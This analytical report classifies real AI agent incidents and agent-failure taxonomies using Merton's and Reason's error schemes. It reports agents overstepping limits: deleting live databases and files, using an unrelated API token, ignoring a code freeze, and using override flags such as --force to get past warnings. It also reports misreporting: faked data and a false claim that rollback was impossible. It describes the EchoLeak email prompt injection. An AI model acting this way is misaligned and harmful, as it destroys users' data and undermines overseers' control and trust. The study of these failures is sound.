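The skill level is the hardest to defend. Van Paassen and colleagues found skills and rules in automation but no knowledge level, while a language-model agent has almost the opposite profile. It works from text and rarely tracks a continuous signal as an autopilot does, unless it is steering a robot. Its closest equivalent to a practised routine is a tool call that it writes without reasoning first. But a coder who labels the call "skill-based" on that basis is guessing, because a call can lack visible reasoning without being automatic.

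## How does each scheme sort known incidents?

This section classifies six incidents from 2025 and 2026, five deletions and one data leak. In each, it treats the agent as the actor and classifies the act that did the damage. Each act gets the error type that fits it best, the next-best type as a rival, and every source on Merton's list that the public evidence supports. Confidence in the error type is high if the evidence nearly rules out the rival, medium if it favours the chosen type, and low if the rival fits nearly as well. The author of this report made all the classifications alone, so there is no measure of agreement between coders (kappa) to report.

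### A live volume deleted to fix a staging problem

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

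Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked. An agent's after-the-fact account is weak evidence, but the command is consistent with this one. The command identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so it doesn't show which environment the volume served.

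This was a mistake under Reason's scheme, because the agent deleted the volume it meant to delete and the fault was in its plan. No account mentions a standard procedure for deleting storage when credentials don't match, so the agent seems to have improvised, misunderstanding how volumes and environments are related. That makes it a knowledge-based mistake (medium confidence).

The best alternative is to classify the incident as a violation. The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them (git is software that tracks versions of a program's code). Deleting a volume isn't a git command, though a careful reader would have seen that the rule's purpose applied. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing and admitted breaking it. But if breaking that rule counts as a violation, so does nearly every mistake, because anyone who acts on a false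 belief has in some sense guessed. Using a key from an unrelated file looks more like evasion, but neither company mentions a rule against it.

Two of Merton's sources apply, both with medium confidence. The agent didn't know that the volume held live data, which is ignorance, and it wrongly inferred that the effects would stay within staging, which is what Merton calls error. Both describe the same gap in its information. Immediacy of interest is also possible, since the agent may have been so intent on clearing the mismatch that it never considered what else might be on the volume. An outside observer couldn't distinguish that from not bothering to check.

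Crane wrote that tokens from Railway, the hosting company, couldn't be limited by operation or environment, so each was effectively a master key. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. He confirms the command and the token, but says customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint partly stands, because the only limits by type of operation that Abdelwahab mentions are for outside apps.

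They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume and that the newest one he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate backups off site, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company has since recovered all the data. Much of the difference is explained by timing, since Crane published about 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery. The discrepancy matters more for Merton's scheme than for the error types, because the agent's act is the same in both versions but the consequence changes from losing three months of bookings to losing them temporarily.

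Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The company has now added the delay to the API and to the backups. The delay suits a knowledge-based mistake, since Reason wants people who face a new problem to be able to try things safely. It would also help someone who had mistyped the volume's code, so Railway didn't need to know the type of error to choose this fix.

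Crane asked for a different safeguard, a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. The type of error does matter for this safeguard. Retyping the volume's code would have caught a slip but not this mistake, because the agent had the code it intended to use. A message stating that the volume belonged to the live system would have supplied the missing fact.

### Two standard procedures that met an exception

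In July 2026 a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. The fullest account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), is in Russian and draws on the developer's Reddit post. It reports that the developer connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to run `prisma migrate diff`, and gave the live database's address as that of the "shadow database".

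*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that older versions of Prisma planned a change by replaying all the earlier changes in a disposable "shadow database", which they erased at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Prisma usually created this database itself. Hosts such as Supabase, which this site used, often don't allow that, so somebody has to supply a database address by hand.

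Prisma therefore erased the live database, affecting all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared completely because the stored history of changes was out of date and didn't include them. The agent stopped to check the damage, then told the developer it had destroyed the database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the event happened on 28 July, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

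This incident closely resembles the imaginary company's emptied database and is just as hard to classify. The agent may have understood what a shadow database is and entered the wrong address, which would be a slip. It may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one. Or it may have assumed that a command called "diff" only compares things. Antipov writes in one place that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one, and in another that Prisma treated it as temporary, but the command shows only what Prisma did.

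"Rule-based mistake" is the best label, with low confidence, because the agent followed a standard procedure that is safe only when there is a spare database. "Slip" fits almost as well. The agent's alarm suggests that it hadn't foreseen the loss, so Merton's ignorance and error both apply, with medium confidence. If it was a slip, only error applies, because the agent would have known what the setting did.

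Prisma 8 has no shadow database. It plans a change by comparing two versions of the database's design offline, so there is no address to get wrong. This remedies this kind of failure, but the company didn't design it in response to this case. Madden's post appeared only two days after the incident, and the company had clearly been building the new version for longer.

An earlier safeguard addressed a different danger, a command meant to delete data. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that the tool would detect popular agents and stop them from running its reset command without explicit permission. In this case, the deletion was a side effect of `migrate diff`, which is meant for planning.

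Madden argues that these losses are failures of tools, not agents. That argument is convenient for a company selling a safer tool, but Madden gives a specific reason to distrust warnings. When a warning stops an automated run, the error message often names the option that overrides it, such as `--force`, and an agent trying to finish its task uses that option. In another case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 tables dropped because a settings file pointed to the live database.

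Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that in September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to update a second copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files in those folders.

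The script logged 55,550 deleted files. By the developer's count, only 7,332 of them (13%) belonged to the old copy, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script also damaged the local git history, which might have helped to restore the files, and the developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The script ran for 103 seconds and had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something.

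SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment, as part of repairing software for analysing stock-options data. That is compatible with Antipov's version, but the accounts go back to the same Reddit post, which is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

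The script apparently did what the agent had written it to do, so this was a mistake, but its level is unclear. Emptying a folder by working through its contents is a familiar routine to which junctions are an exception, and this favours the rule level. But the agent was writing its own script because the existing one had failed, and it misunderstood what the folders were, which favours the knowledge level. The code here is a rule-based mistake, with low confidence. More evidence might not help, because Reason's definitions don't make clear whether a new program made of familiar steps follows a rule or results from reasoning.

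Merton's remarks on habit fit this case well. The procedure had always worked, but it depended on there being no links to other places, and the agent didn't check for them. Ignorance also applies, because the agent either didn't know the junctions were there or didn't know how its script would treat them. Confidence in this classification is medium. The best alternative is Merton's category of error alone, which would apply if the agent knew both facts but failed to put them together.

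These accounts describe no specific fix by the tool's maker. Antipov recommends keeping a separate backup and checking any deletion command before it runs. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can reach, but on Windows it works only with WSL2, an added Linux system.

### Instructions ignored or lost

Replit is an online service whose agent builds and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) adds that a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes, was in force.

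Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent later wrote that it had panicked and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". In the post announcing the deletion, Lemkin also complained of Replit "constantly ignoring code freezes" (reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*).

If Lemkin's complaint is accurate, the agent had broken the same rule before, which favours classifying the incident as a violation. But public accounts don't show what was in its context window when it ran the command. If the freeze instruction had dropped out of the window each time, repeated lapses would have looked the same as repeated violations. The best classification is therefore a violation, with low confidence, and a lapse is the most plausible alternative.

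This case can't yet be classified under Merton's list because nobody has established what the agent expected the command to do. Merton's subject is unanticipated consequences, so the loss falls outside it if the agent expected to lose the data. If the agent expected a smaller change, ignorance or error in Merton's sense would apply. The word "panicked" suggests immediacy of interest, but it comes from the agent's own later description.

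The agent did other things that need their own codes. The Register reports that it faked data. The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be undone, although The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but later said it was wrong. The agent may have lacked information about Replit's features, or it may have made up a plausible answer. The false answer could have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had stopped trying to recover the data.

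Geeks Around Globe lists separate databases and safer rollback among Replit's fixes. These change the equipment, whereas Reason would respond to a violation by looking at motives and supervision. Once development has its own database, an agent that ignores a freeze can do much less harm, regardless of why it ignores it.

In February 2026 an agent on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer, deleted a Meta researcher's email, reportedly because compaction had dropped an instruction. The email experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues makes that cause likely. It isn't certain, because their agents occasionally deleted email even when the summary had kept the instruction.

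This incident is coded as a lapse, with medium confidence, and the most likely alternative is a violation. Anyone with the stored summary could check whether it included the instruction. If it was a lapse, the remedy is to restate the instruction after every compaction, as the experimenters did with some success. It isn't clear whether anyone adopted this remedy for the researcher's agent.

Merton's list fits awkwardly again. The agent must have expected that deleting the emails would make them disappear. It presumably did not foresee that their owner would object, since after compaction it lacked the instruction that would have made this clear. The case is therefore coded as ignorance, with low confidence. A strict coder would leave it out because the agent foresaw the deletion itself.

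### Looking for a slip in four deleted home folders

None of these five cases is clearly a slip, such as one wrong word in a delete command. Four reports of agents deleting a user's home folder, which holds most of the user's own files, come closer.

In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command, which Claude found when it examined the log afterwards: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, and the last is the standard abbreviation for the home folder. No sensible plan for tidying a project includes deleting the home folder, so this looks like a slip. It could plausibly be a mistake instead if the project contained a folder actually named "~", perhaps left over from an earlier error. The agent may have meant to delete that folder without realising how the computer would read the name. A list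 of the project's folders from just before the deletion would help to decide between the two.

In August 2026, a Windows user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and it deleted the user's whole profile folder and replied, "Sorry, typo," according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent had concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and set out to remove it. It apparently expected an address beginning `C:\Users\` and took `/c/Users/`, the same location in another notation, for the misplaced backup. If so, the error was a mistake rather than a slip, because the agent typed the address it intended but was wrong about what was there. Anyone who accepted the agent's explanation of a typo would wrongly classify the error as a slip.

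GPT-5.6 in Codex also repeatedly made similar deletions. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on an investigation into a handful of reports. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the system's name for the home folder's location, to mean a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder. Sottiaux calls this "an honest mistake", but it resembles the case of the person who types a sentence into a text editor that is in command mode. If the model wrote the command it had planned while the name still meant the real folder, Norman would call it a slip, but it would be a mistake under Reason's questions. More evidence wouldn't settle which label is right, because both fit the facts. In the most common circumstances, users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which does suggest a remedy.

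How a coder classifies the fourth case depends on which account they read. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked Claude Fable for a mechanism to delete the temporary files that agents leave behind. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) writes that Claude tested the mechanism by running a delete command on his home folder, and that the protection didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which usually means that one name was used for two different things. It also reports that an automatic safety measure had switched the work from Fable to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Guillemot's account, the agent planned a reckless test, which is a mistake. If a name collision redirected a sound test to the wrong folder, the failure is closer to a slip.

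### When somebody else wants the harm

EchoLeak, a flaw researchers reported in 2025, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Anyone who exploited it to steal data would have intended the harm, unlike the people involved in the cases discussed so far.

As Ezell and colleagues noted, the public evidence doesn't show whether Copilot recognised the hidden commands as malicious. If it didn't, this was a rule-based mistake. Following instructions is a good rule for an assistant, but Copilot applied it to text it should have treated only as information. If it recognised the commands as malicious and knew it shouldn't obey them, it committed a violation. A mistake requires fewer assumptions, so the code is rule-based mistake, with low confidence. If Copilot didn't foresee the leak, Merton's categories of ignorance and error both apply, also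 with low confidence.

These labels describe why the agent complied, but they leave out the person who wrote the email. Both schemes classify an action by what the actor foresaw or intended. An attacker who gets the data has foreseen the result, intended it and carried out the plan correctly. Reason does mention sabotage and terrorism as violations in which the person intends the harm, so a coder could label the attacker too. That label would be separate from the agent's, and it wouldn't explain how the attack got past the agent.

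Classifying the payment of a forged invoice only as the clerk's mistake, and leaving the forger's crime to the police, is a reasonable way to describe the clerk's act, but it can mislead people about the remedy. Reason's account of misapplied rules assumes that exceptions arise by accident and are usually rare. A doctor who guesses flu for a feverish child relies on those odds, which are useless if somebody is choosing which children the doctor sees and covering up the rash. An attacker similarly creates an exception on purpose and hides the countersigns.

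An attacker can also adapt, trying another form of hidden instruction once an agent learns to recognise one. Teaching doctors the exceptions to a rule works for a disease like meningitis because its symptoms don't change once doctors have learned them. Merton's self-defeating prediction comes closest to describing the attacker's adaptation, because people who hear a prediction act in ways that make it false. But it concerns public forecasts, and a secret attack isn't a response to one.

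The framework of Ezell and colleagues can better account for a third party, because a coder can record the hostile email as a contextual factor beside the agent's own error. The other two schemes would need an extra yes-or-no question about whether anyone else intended the harm. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, which makes sense whether Copilot was deceived or compliant, since users couldn't be expected to find instructions hidden from them.

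### The codes side by side

The table gives the main code for each of the six incidents. It leaves out the four home folders, for which the evidence is thinner.

| Incident | Error type | Best rival | Merton's sources | Best rival | Remedy adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **PocketOS**, April 2026 | Knowledge-based mistake (medium) | Violation | Ignorance and Merton's error (medium) | Immediacy of interest | 48-hour undo for deletions through the API |
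| **Opus 5 and Prisma**, July 2026 | Rule-based mistake (low) | Slip | Ignorance and Merton's error (medium) | Merton's error alone | No shadow database in Prisma 8 |
| **48,000 files**, September 2026 | Rule-based mistake (low) | Knowledge-based mistake | Ignorance and Merton's error (medium) | Merton's error alone | None reported |
| **Replit**, July 2025 | Violation (low) | Lapse | Unplaced | Immediacy of interest | Separate databases and safer rollback |
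| **OpenClaw**, February 2026 | Lapse (medium) | Violation | Ignorance (low) | Unplaced | Not established |
| **EchoLeak**, 2025 | Rule-based mistake (low) | Violation | Ignorance and Merton's error (low) | Unplaced | Fix on Microsoft's servers |

Merton's list leaves one case unplaced and puts four others under both ignorance and what Merton calls error. Better evidence would seldom narrow these four to one class, because acting on a false belief usually involves both. The overlap doesn't break his scheme, since he never meant his sources to exclude one another. But an investigator learns little about four very different failures when they all get the same two labels.

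Every case can be placed under an error type, but in four cases two types fit about equally well. Three of these are hard to place mainly because evidence is missing. For Replit, a copy of the context window from when the agent ran the command would show whether the freeze was still in it. For the Prisma deletion and EchoLeak, investigators could replay the agent with one thing changed, such as adding a note that Prisma erases the shadow database in the first case, or that the email comes from a stranger in the second. The fourth case, the script that followed the junctions, is hard to place because of the definitions themselves.

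Neither scheme pointed clearly to the remedies, which are known for four of the six incidents. The human-error label for the Railway incident suggested something like Railway's undo period. But "rule-based mistake" would have suggested teaching the agent about shadow databases, whereas Prisma removed them, and "violation" would have suggested looking at motives and supervision, whereas Replit separated its databases. Too little is public about Microsoft's fix to compare it with the labels. Merton's labels matched the remedies less well. Ignorance suggests giving the agent the missing fact before it acts, and none of the three remedies described in any detail does that.

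This may have more to do with who chose the remedy. Railway and Prisma don't train the model, so they changed the parts they controlled. Those changes protect customers from several types of error at once. A label for the agent's own error is more useful to someone who can change its training or instructions. Model developers may have made such changes without announcing them.

The six publicised incidents are also not a representative sample of agent failures. Five of them are deletions, which owners notice at once and journalists like to report. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes another deletion, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database holding years of course data while updating a website with Claude Code. Journalists are unlikely to report on an agent that deletes the wrong folder and restores it from a backup, or one that gets a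 figure wrong in a spreadsheet.

Repeated coverage doesn't add independent evidence either. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Prisma deletion. One is the developer's own post, and another dates the event to early August. At least three of the five deletions involved Claude models, but nobody can tell whether that is a high proportion without knowing how many people use each model for such work.

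The table contains no clear slips, but this is equally weak evidence that agents rarely make them. A mistyped name usually matches nothing, so the command fails and the agent tries again. A slip becomes an incident only when the wrong name belongs to something important.

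## How well does each scheme cover the failures counted in agent logs?

Publicised incidents are mostly dramatic deletions. Several research groups have instead collected the logs of hundreds or thousands of agent runs and labelled what went wrong, including failures that did no harm. They read the logs, grouped similar failures and named the groups, rather than starting from a theory of human error. To see how well Merton's list and the human-error types cover these failures, we have to translate the researchers' classes into each scheme.

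### How researchers drew classes from logs

The best-known of these taxonomies is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several agents share a task, for example one writing a program and another testing it. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the method used to build MAST as grounded theory, in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups: faults in how people specified or designed the system, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work.

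*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cemri and colleagues derived the modes from a little over 150 tasks. The labelled collection later grew to more than 1,600 runs from seven systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the human coders' kappa (agreement beyond chance) as 0.88, which is high. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model labeller to handle the volume, and the human coders' kappa doesn't show that the model's labels are reliable.

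*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller but more detailed study. Four annotators with debugging experience marked every faulty step in 148 runs in which agents looked up facts on the web or fixed software bugs. They found 841 errors, between five and six per run. The error classes fall into three areas: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution, which includes problems like expired credentials and servers that refuse requests. Labelling and checking one run took nearly two hours.

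Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement but no kappa. Their evidence is that reviewers changed only 5% to 6% of the steps in the 63 runs they checked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 575 of the 1,987 steps in the collection contained an error, and leaving an error-free step unchanged counts as agreement. If all the changes were to steps with errors, the reviewers changed roughly one in five of those steps.

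Badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions made up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. These frequencies also need careful interpretation, because the researchers deliberately gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

One of TRAIL's examples shows that these classes can sort failures differently from Reason's. An agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen. Deshpande and colleagues label this a tool selection error and place it under decision-making. Under Reason's questions, it is a slip, because the agent selected the right tool and then did something else.

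In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) tried to unify the field by merging every failure category named in 27 papers, more than sixty in all, into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of the tests. The last cluster contains faults in measurement, which neither Merton's scheme nor Reason's could be expected to cover. Merging also discards distinctions that matter for a theory of error. For instance, Albayaydh et al. grouped made-up tool names with the wrong number of tool calls because both concern identifying the tool, although a made-up name could be a slip and a missing call could be a lapse.

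They are somewhat reassured that MAST's groups map closely onto their own clusters, but the match isn't independent confirmation because MAST's fourteen modes were among the categories they merged. They acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of the four. The researchers ran three models in two agent programs on 465 research tasks, for a total of 2,790 runs. Language models proposed possible errors, and seven experts confirmed, corrected or added to them. Each expert spent over 300 hours, which comes to at least 45 minutes of expert time per run. Three models then wrote free-form explanations of each error. The researchers reduced these to 4,631 short reasons, had them clustered in stages, and edited the clusters by hand into 18 classes of fault.

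### MAST recoded into both schemes

MAST has the most complete published frequencies, so it is the best candidate for recoding. The shares in the table come from Cemri and colleagues, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also lists several of them. They add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, because a run may contain several failures.

The author alone coded the last two columns, using the definitions of the modes and not the logs. An error type is listed alone only if the definition settles which type applies. Merton's "error" is listed alone if the definition describes a fault in judging, choosing or acting, without suggesting that the agent lacked information. The author also assumed that each failure had some consequence the agent did not foresee.

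| MAST failure mode | Share | Error type | Merton's sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Lapse or mistake | Merton's error |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Slip | Merton's error |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | Mistake | Ignorance and Merton's error |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Could be any | Merton's error |
| Checking the work wrongly | 9.1% | Mistake | Merton's error |
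| Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% | None | None |
| Drifting off the task | 7.4% | Lapse or mistake | Merton's error |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Mistake | Ignorance and Merton's error |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Lapse or mistake | Merton's error |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | Lapse | Ignorance |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | None | None |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | None | None |
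| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Could be any | Merton's error |
| Withholding information | 0.8% | None | None |

For Merton's list, the totals are:

- **Merton's error alone:** 15.7 + 13.2 + 11.8 + 9.1 + 7.4 + 6.2 + 1.5 = 64.9%
- **Ignorance, with or without Merton's error:** 12.4 + 6.8 + 2.8 = 22.0%
- **None of his sources:** 8.2 + 2.2 + 1.9 + 0.8 = 13.1%

For the human-error types, they are:

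- **One clear type:** 13.2 (slips) + 2.8 (lapses) + 28.3 (mistakes) = 44.3%
- **More than one possible type:** 15.7 + 11.8 + 7.4 + 6.2 + 1.5 = 42.6%
- **No type:** 13.1%, the same four modes as above

Merton's list covers most of the failures but puts nearly two thirds of them under a single label. The human-error types divide the failures more finely but leave the type undecided for almost as many failures as they classify. For example, when an agent runs the same search twice, MAST records only that it repeated a step. The agent may have forgotten the first search, which is a lapse, or may have expected a second attempt to work, which is a mistake.

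Three of the four modes that fit neither scheme, accounting for 4.9% of the failures, involve problems in what passes between agents. A coder could label one agent's part in such a failure, but the failure depends on what each agent knew. These modes are surprisingly rare. MAST's "inter-agent misalignment" group makes up 32.3% of failures, but most of these consist of an agent drifting off the task, acting against its own reasoning or not asking for clarification, which a single agent can do by itself.

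The other kind, the missing check, accounts for 8.2%. If an agent planned to check its work and forgot, that was a lapse. But the developer may never have told any agent to check, and then the omission is in the design. A missing check also explains only why an earlier error survived, not why the agent made it.

Broken tools would be another gap in both schemes. MAST has no class for them, so the recoding can't measure the gap. TRAIL has such classes, and Deshpande and colleagues found these errors rare, but they warn that the errors can be catastrophic because agents often can't recover from them.

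### How much weight the percentages can bear

The slips are the least certain entry. In the poker experiment, the models' actions rarely contradicted their decisions, but their decisions often contradicted their reasoning, which looked more like a rule-based mistake. The MAST mode counted here as slips doesn't separate the two. If it contains both, its 13.2% belongs with the undecided cases, and the share with one clear type falls from 44.3% to 31.1%. Merton's total wouldn't change, because his category of error includes both.

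No failures in the table fall under immediacy of interest, basic values or self-defeating predictions. This may reflect how the modes are defined more than how the agents behaved. "Disobeying the task specification" could include an agent so intent on finishing that it never thought about what the specification was meant to protect, but failures are counted under this mode whatever the reason for the disobedience. Violations could also be counted there, since MAST has no separate mode for them.

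The frequencies also depend on the version and the kind of system. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for MAST's three groups, compared with 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% in the figures used here. Changing the kind of system can remove whole classes of failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different principals and keep their information private. It found no counterpart there to repeating steps, losing the conversation history or restarting the conversation, because these failures depend on a shared process. Together, those three modes account for 20.7% of the failures in the table.

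Common failures aren't always harmful. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to runs of newer models, incorrect checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Wang and colleagues found that evidence gaps were the most frequent error in research tasks, but runs with several rarer faults, such as missed checks, were more likely to fail. They also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. An error taxonomy can classify those errors, but Merton's list applies only if they led to something the agent did not foresee.

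### Why one operator stopped classifying by location

For eight weeks, Wu studied a single system, a personal assistant built on OpenClaw with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information, write summaries and send them to the user. Wu counted only silent failures, which occurred in live use while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. There were 22 between April and June 2026, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days.

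Wu first sorted them by location, meaning the job or file that had failed, and then threw that draft away. The same fault kept turning up in unrelated jobs, so knowing where one failure had happened didn't help to predict or prevent the next. The replacement sorts failures by mechanism, which Wu defines as how the error escaped notice:

| Mechanism | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
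| The code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings | 4 |
| A program suppressed an error or stripped out its cause | 5 |
| A model or script turned an error into plausible false content | 4 |
| Somebody skipped an operating step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 |

The change had practical benefits. When Wu turned a lesson about a mechanism into an automatic scan of all the code, the recorded failures of that kind didn't recur. Failures sometimes recurred when the lesson led only to a repair in one place. In one case, an omission that Wu had fixed at one site reappeared at eight others two days later. The follow-up was short, though, and the classes have had no independent test. Wu and Claude, which helped run the system and write up the incidents, did all the classifying, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between independent coders.

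Wu's experience supports one principle behind theory-based schemes, that knowing how a failure arises helps more in preventing it than knowing where it appears. Merton and Reason both classify failures by the process that produces them, but they describe processes in an actor, which most of Wu's are not. Only Wu's fourth class is defined by the kind of false content that models produce, and one of its four incidents came from an ordinary script.

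One incident in that class began when a malformed character in web text caused a request to fail. A logging fault then put the error messages where the next model expected summaries of notes. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user. A coder could call this a mistake or, in Merton's terms, ignorance and error, since the model took error messages for news. Those labels are defensible, but they would direct attention to the model, whereas Wu's most important repair was to the logging, where changing a few characters sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

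Another incident fits the human-error types much better. The assistant noted in a file called HEARTBEAT.md that it had finished a task. It was using the file as a notepad, but the surrounding program treated any text there as an instruction to answer with a fixed acknowledgement, which the program then deleted before sending. The user got no replies for 13 hours. The assistant wrote exactly what it meant to, so this was a mistake, caused by ignorance of what the file did.

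The error types can also describe the people around the agent. One new job never ran because its last step, adding it to the schedule, depended on somebody remembering. If that person forgot, the failure was their lapse, in Reason's ordinary sense, and not the agent's.

### Classes from data or from a theory?

Classes drawn from logs have the advantage of describing failures that happened. Someone working from Reason's 1990 book would probably not have proposed a class for error messages that a model turns into news. Classes drawn from logs also stay close to what a log shows. A coder can see that an agent repeated a step without having to decide why it did, which probably helps explain MAST's high kappa.

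But a list built from past failures may not cover the next one. Wu checked the system's automatic audit against the first 15 incidents and found that the version in place before each incident would not have fully caught it. In 12 cases, this was because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. After Wu added new checks, the audit could at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. The audit was a set of checks rather than a taxonomy, but a list of classes taken from old logs has the same weakness.

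A theory can provide a category for a failure before anyone has observed it. The distinction between carrying out a plan badly and having a bad plan applies to any actor with a plan, whatever tools it uses. The distinction also helps an investigator decide what to look for next. If an agent repeats steps, asking whether this was a lapse or a mistake leads the investigator to check whether the result of the first attempt was still in the context window. The label "repeating steps" doesn't suggest that check.

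The objection is that a theory can also miss failures, and more systematically. MAST's researchers could add a fifteenth mode if they found a new kind of failure. A coder committed to Reason's questions might keep assigning failures that occur between agents to the nearest type, and the table of results would look complete. The recoding left 13.1% unclassified only because it allowed "none" as an answer.

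A failure can carry two labels, so a coder doesn't have to choose between the two schemes. Wang and colleagues label each faulty step once for what the agent was doing and once for why the step was wrong. This lets them separate how often a stage occurs from how risky it is. Errors occurred in 2.9% of the steps spent retrieving information and 60.5% of those spent making decisions. A coder could combine MAST with Reason in the same way, using the MAST mode to record what the log shows and Reason's error type to explain it, and marking the error type "undecided" if there isn't enough evidence.

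### Can a model do the labelling?

Researchers would like models to label agent logs because labelling them by hand is slow. In May 2025, Deshpande and colleagues asked eight models to find the errors in TRAIL's logs and name their types. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the web tasks, 5% on the bug-fixing tasks and 11% on the two sets combined. Three of the eight couldn't process the bug-fixing logs because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens. A million-token context window can now hold a log of average length, but the longest ran to over two million tokens.

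In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted one of ten kinds of failure into each of 303 runs, then tested how well models could find and name it. GPT-5.1, reading a whole log at once, found the faulty step in 3.6% of runs and named the right kind of failure in 18.2%. Since the ten kinds were about equally common, random guessing would name the right one about 10% of the time.

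The same model did far better inside AgentScope, a program that Bi and colleagues built to divide up the work. AgentScope turns the log into a graph of steps, each with its purpose, reasoning and action. It then asks the model a separate, narrow question about each kind of failure, such as whether an action matched the purpose of the step before it. After collecting all the possible failures, it chooses the one that best explains the outcome. GPT-5.1's scores rose to 31.4% for identifying the step and 45.9% for identifying the kind of failure.

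Scores on TRAIL and on this test aren't comparable, but Who&When, an older set of 184 hand-labelled runs, gives a fairer idea of progress. Its harder part has 58 runs from hand-built agent systems. GPT-4o found the exact step in 17.2% of these when it read the log step by step, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with AgentScope found it in 25.9%. Most of the improvement seems to come from structuring the task, because newer models on their own weren't consistently better than GPT-4o.

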